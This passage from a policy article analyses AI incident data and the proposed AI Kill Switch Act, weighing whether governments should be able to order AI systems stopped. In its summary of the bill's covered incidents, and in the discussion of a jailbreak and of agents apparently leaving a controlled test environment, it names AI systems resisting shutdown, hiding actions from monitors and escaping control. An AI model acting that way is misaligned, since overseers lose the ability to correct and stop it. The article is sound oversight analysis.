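| Economic, such as fraud | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal, such as biased risk scores | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The pattern also reverses as systems become more autonomous. Legal authority was the missing element for 87% of systems that only produce an output, 58% of those that assist a human decision and 14% of those that act by themselves. A law that lets an official order an agent stopped may therefore achieve little unless it also requires companies to build a way to stop it.

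That inference rests on few cases. Only 35 of the 632 incidents involved autonomous systems, and the 30 with a technical gap included 15 vehicles, eight robots and six software agents. An incident involving a software agent that handles invoices may have more in common with a fraud case than with a robotaxi incident.

The coding is uncertain too. Before Perez resolved the differences, the two models' codes matched on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the codes had matched and changed five. There is no measure of agreement for the split between legal and technical gaps, which depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, while acknowledging that platforms can't reliably screen out such material in advance. Giving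 that limitation more weight would make many of those cases technical gaps instead.

The 80% figure is also easy to misread, because if many incidents end within seconds, a high rate of "no stop" reflects how quickly the harm happened as much as any failure to intervene. When a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in 2016, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counted this as no stop because the harm was already over. Yet Perez counted Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash in 2018 as a stop.

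### The AI Kill Switch Act

A short bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require both the authority to order a stop and the means to carry it out. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026, covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system, or a product built on one, to others and that earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update both definitions annually. The bill would not cover the invoice agent's provider unless that provider was very large, but it would probably cover the company that developed the agent's model.

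Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. All four act on the model or on access to it, so none would revoke the invoice agent's tokens or cancel the payments it had already requested.

The sponsors' announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), describes the bill as establishing a graduated response, but the text obliges the Secretary only to consider requiring intermediate steps, such as throttling the system, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. An emergency order would still have to be proportionate to the incident.

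The Secretary could issue such an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a system hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

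The Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a stop, but neither could block it, so the decision would rest with one person. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then verify compliance by audit or inspection.

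A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $20 million is about 15 days' revenue from the technology. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from it would take in more each day than the maximum daily fine, though the government could also sue to enforce the order.

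The bill has not become law. Perez found that it was still with a House subcommittee in early October, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### Should a government be able to order a stop?

Lieu argues that the June withdrawal proves the need for such a law, because Washington had to improvise with a trade rule that left it no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He describes June fairly, but the bill might not have helped. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak in tests, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Without evidence that someone had exploited the flaw outside a test, the Secretary would probably have had no covered incident to act on. The same exclusion might cover the intrusion at Hugging Face, which began as an OpenAI test. The government could argue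 that the agents had left the controlled environment required by the bill's definition of red-teaming, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

A better argument for public authority is that a company deciding whether to stop its own system may count only its own losses. In the earlier example, wrongly stopping the whole service cost $2 million and missing a necessary stop cost $10 million, so stopping made sense once an alert had a 17% chance of being real. If the company expects to bear only $1 million of that $10 million, because its customers and their suppliers bear the rest, it will wait until the chance reaches 67%. An official who counts everyone's losses would still stop at 17%. Liability law could narrow this gap, but usually only after the harm has occurred.

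Officials also have reasons to misjudge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Nobody has shown that the order was a punishment, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because there are no published criteria for using the power. Days before Anthropic lost two models to the order, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, but he wanted it tied to third-party assessments and protected against political favouritism.

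Opponents also see the switch as a danger. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article, compares it with an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Within a year, researchers had found a flaw that let others exploit that access. The comparison is weak for models that a company runs on its own servers. Anthropic cut off Fable within hours without any new equipment, and under the bill the company would still operate the switch, so the government would hold no key that could be stolen. The danger is that someone could forge an order, so Perez wants companies to authenticate each order and check that the sender has authority to give it. The article is more persuasive on trust abroad. A foreign government may hesitate to run its power grid on agents that a US official can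 turn off, though the June order already gave it reason to worry without any new law.

A government order can come too late to prevent some harms. In June the government moved unusually fast, but about a day still passed between Amazon's call and the loss of access. That may be soon enough for a model that will stay dangerous for months, but not for an agent that is emptying accounts now, so an official's order can't replace a shutdown switch controlled by the people running the system.

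An order to stop can also outlast its reasons. Perez proposes that each order expire after a short period unless the government shows again that it is necessary, and that it state from the start the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they are met. An agent stops when its token expires, but a system may start running again if officials forget to renew the order, which would be a serious flaw if the danger remained. The House bill, however, sets no end date, so a company whose appeals failed would stay shut down until the Secretary changed course. With a seven-day limit, the Commerce Department would have had to justify its June order again on the 19th and 26th.
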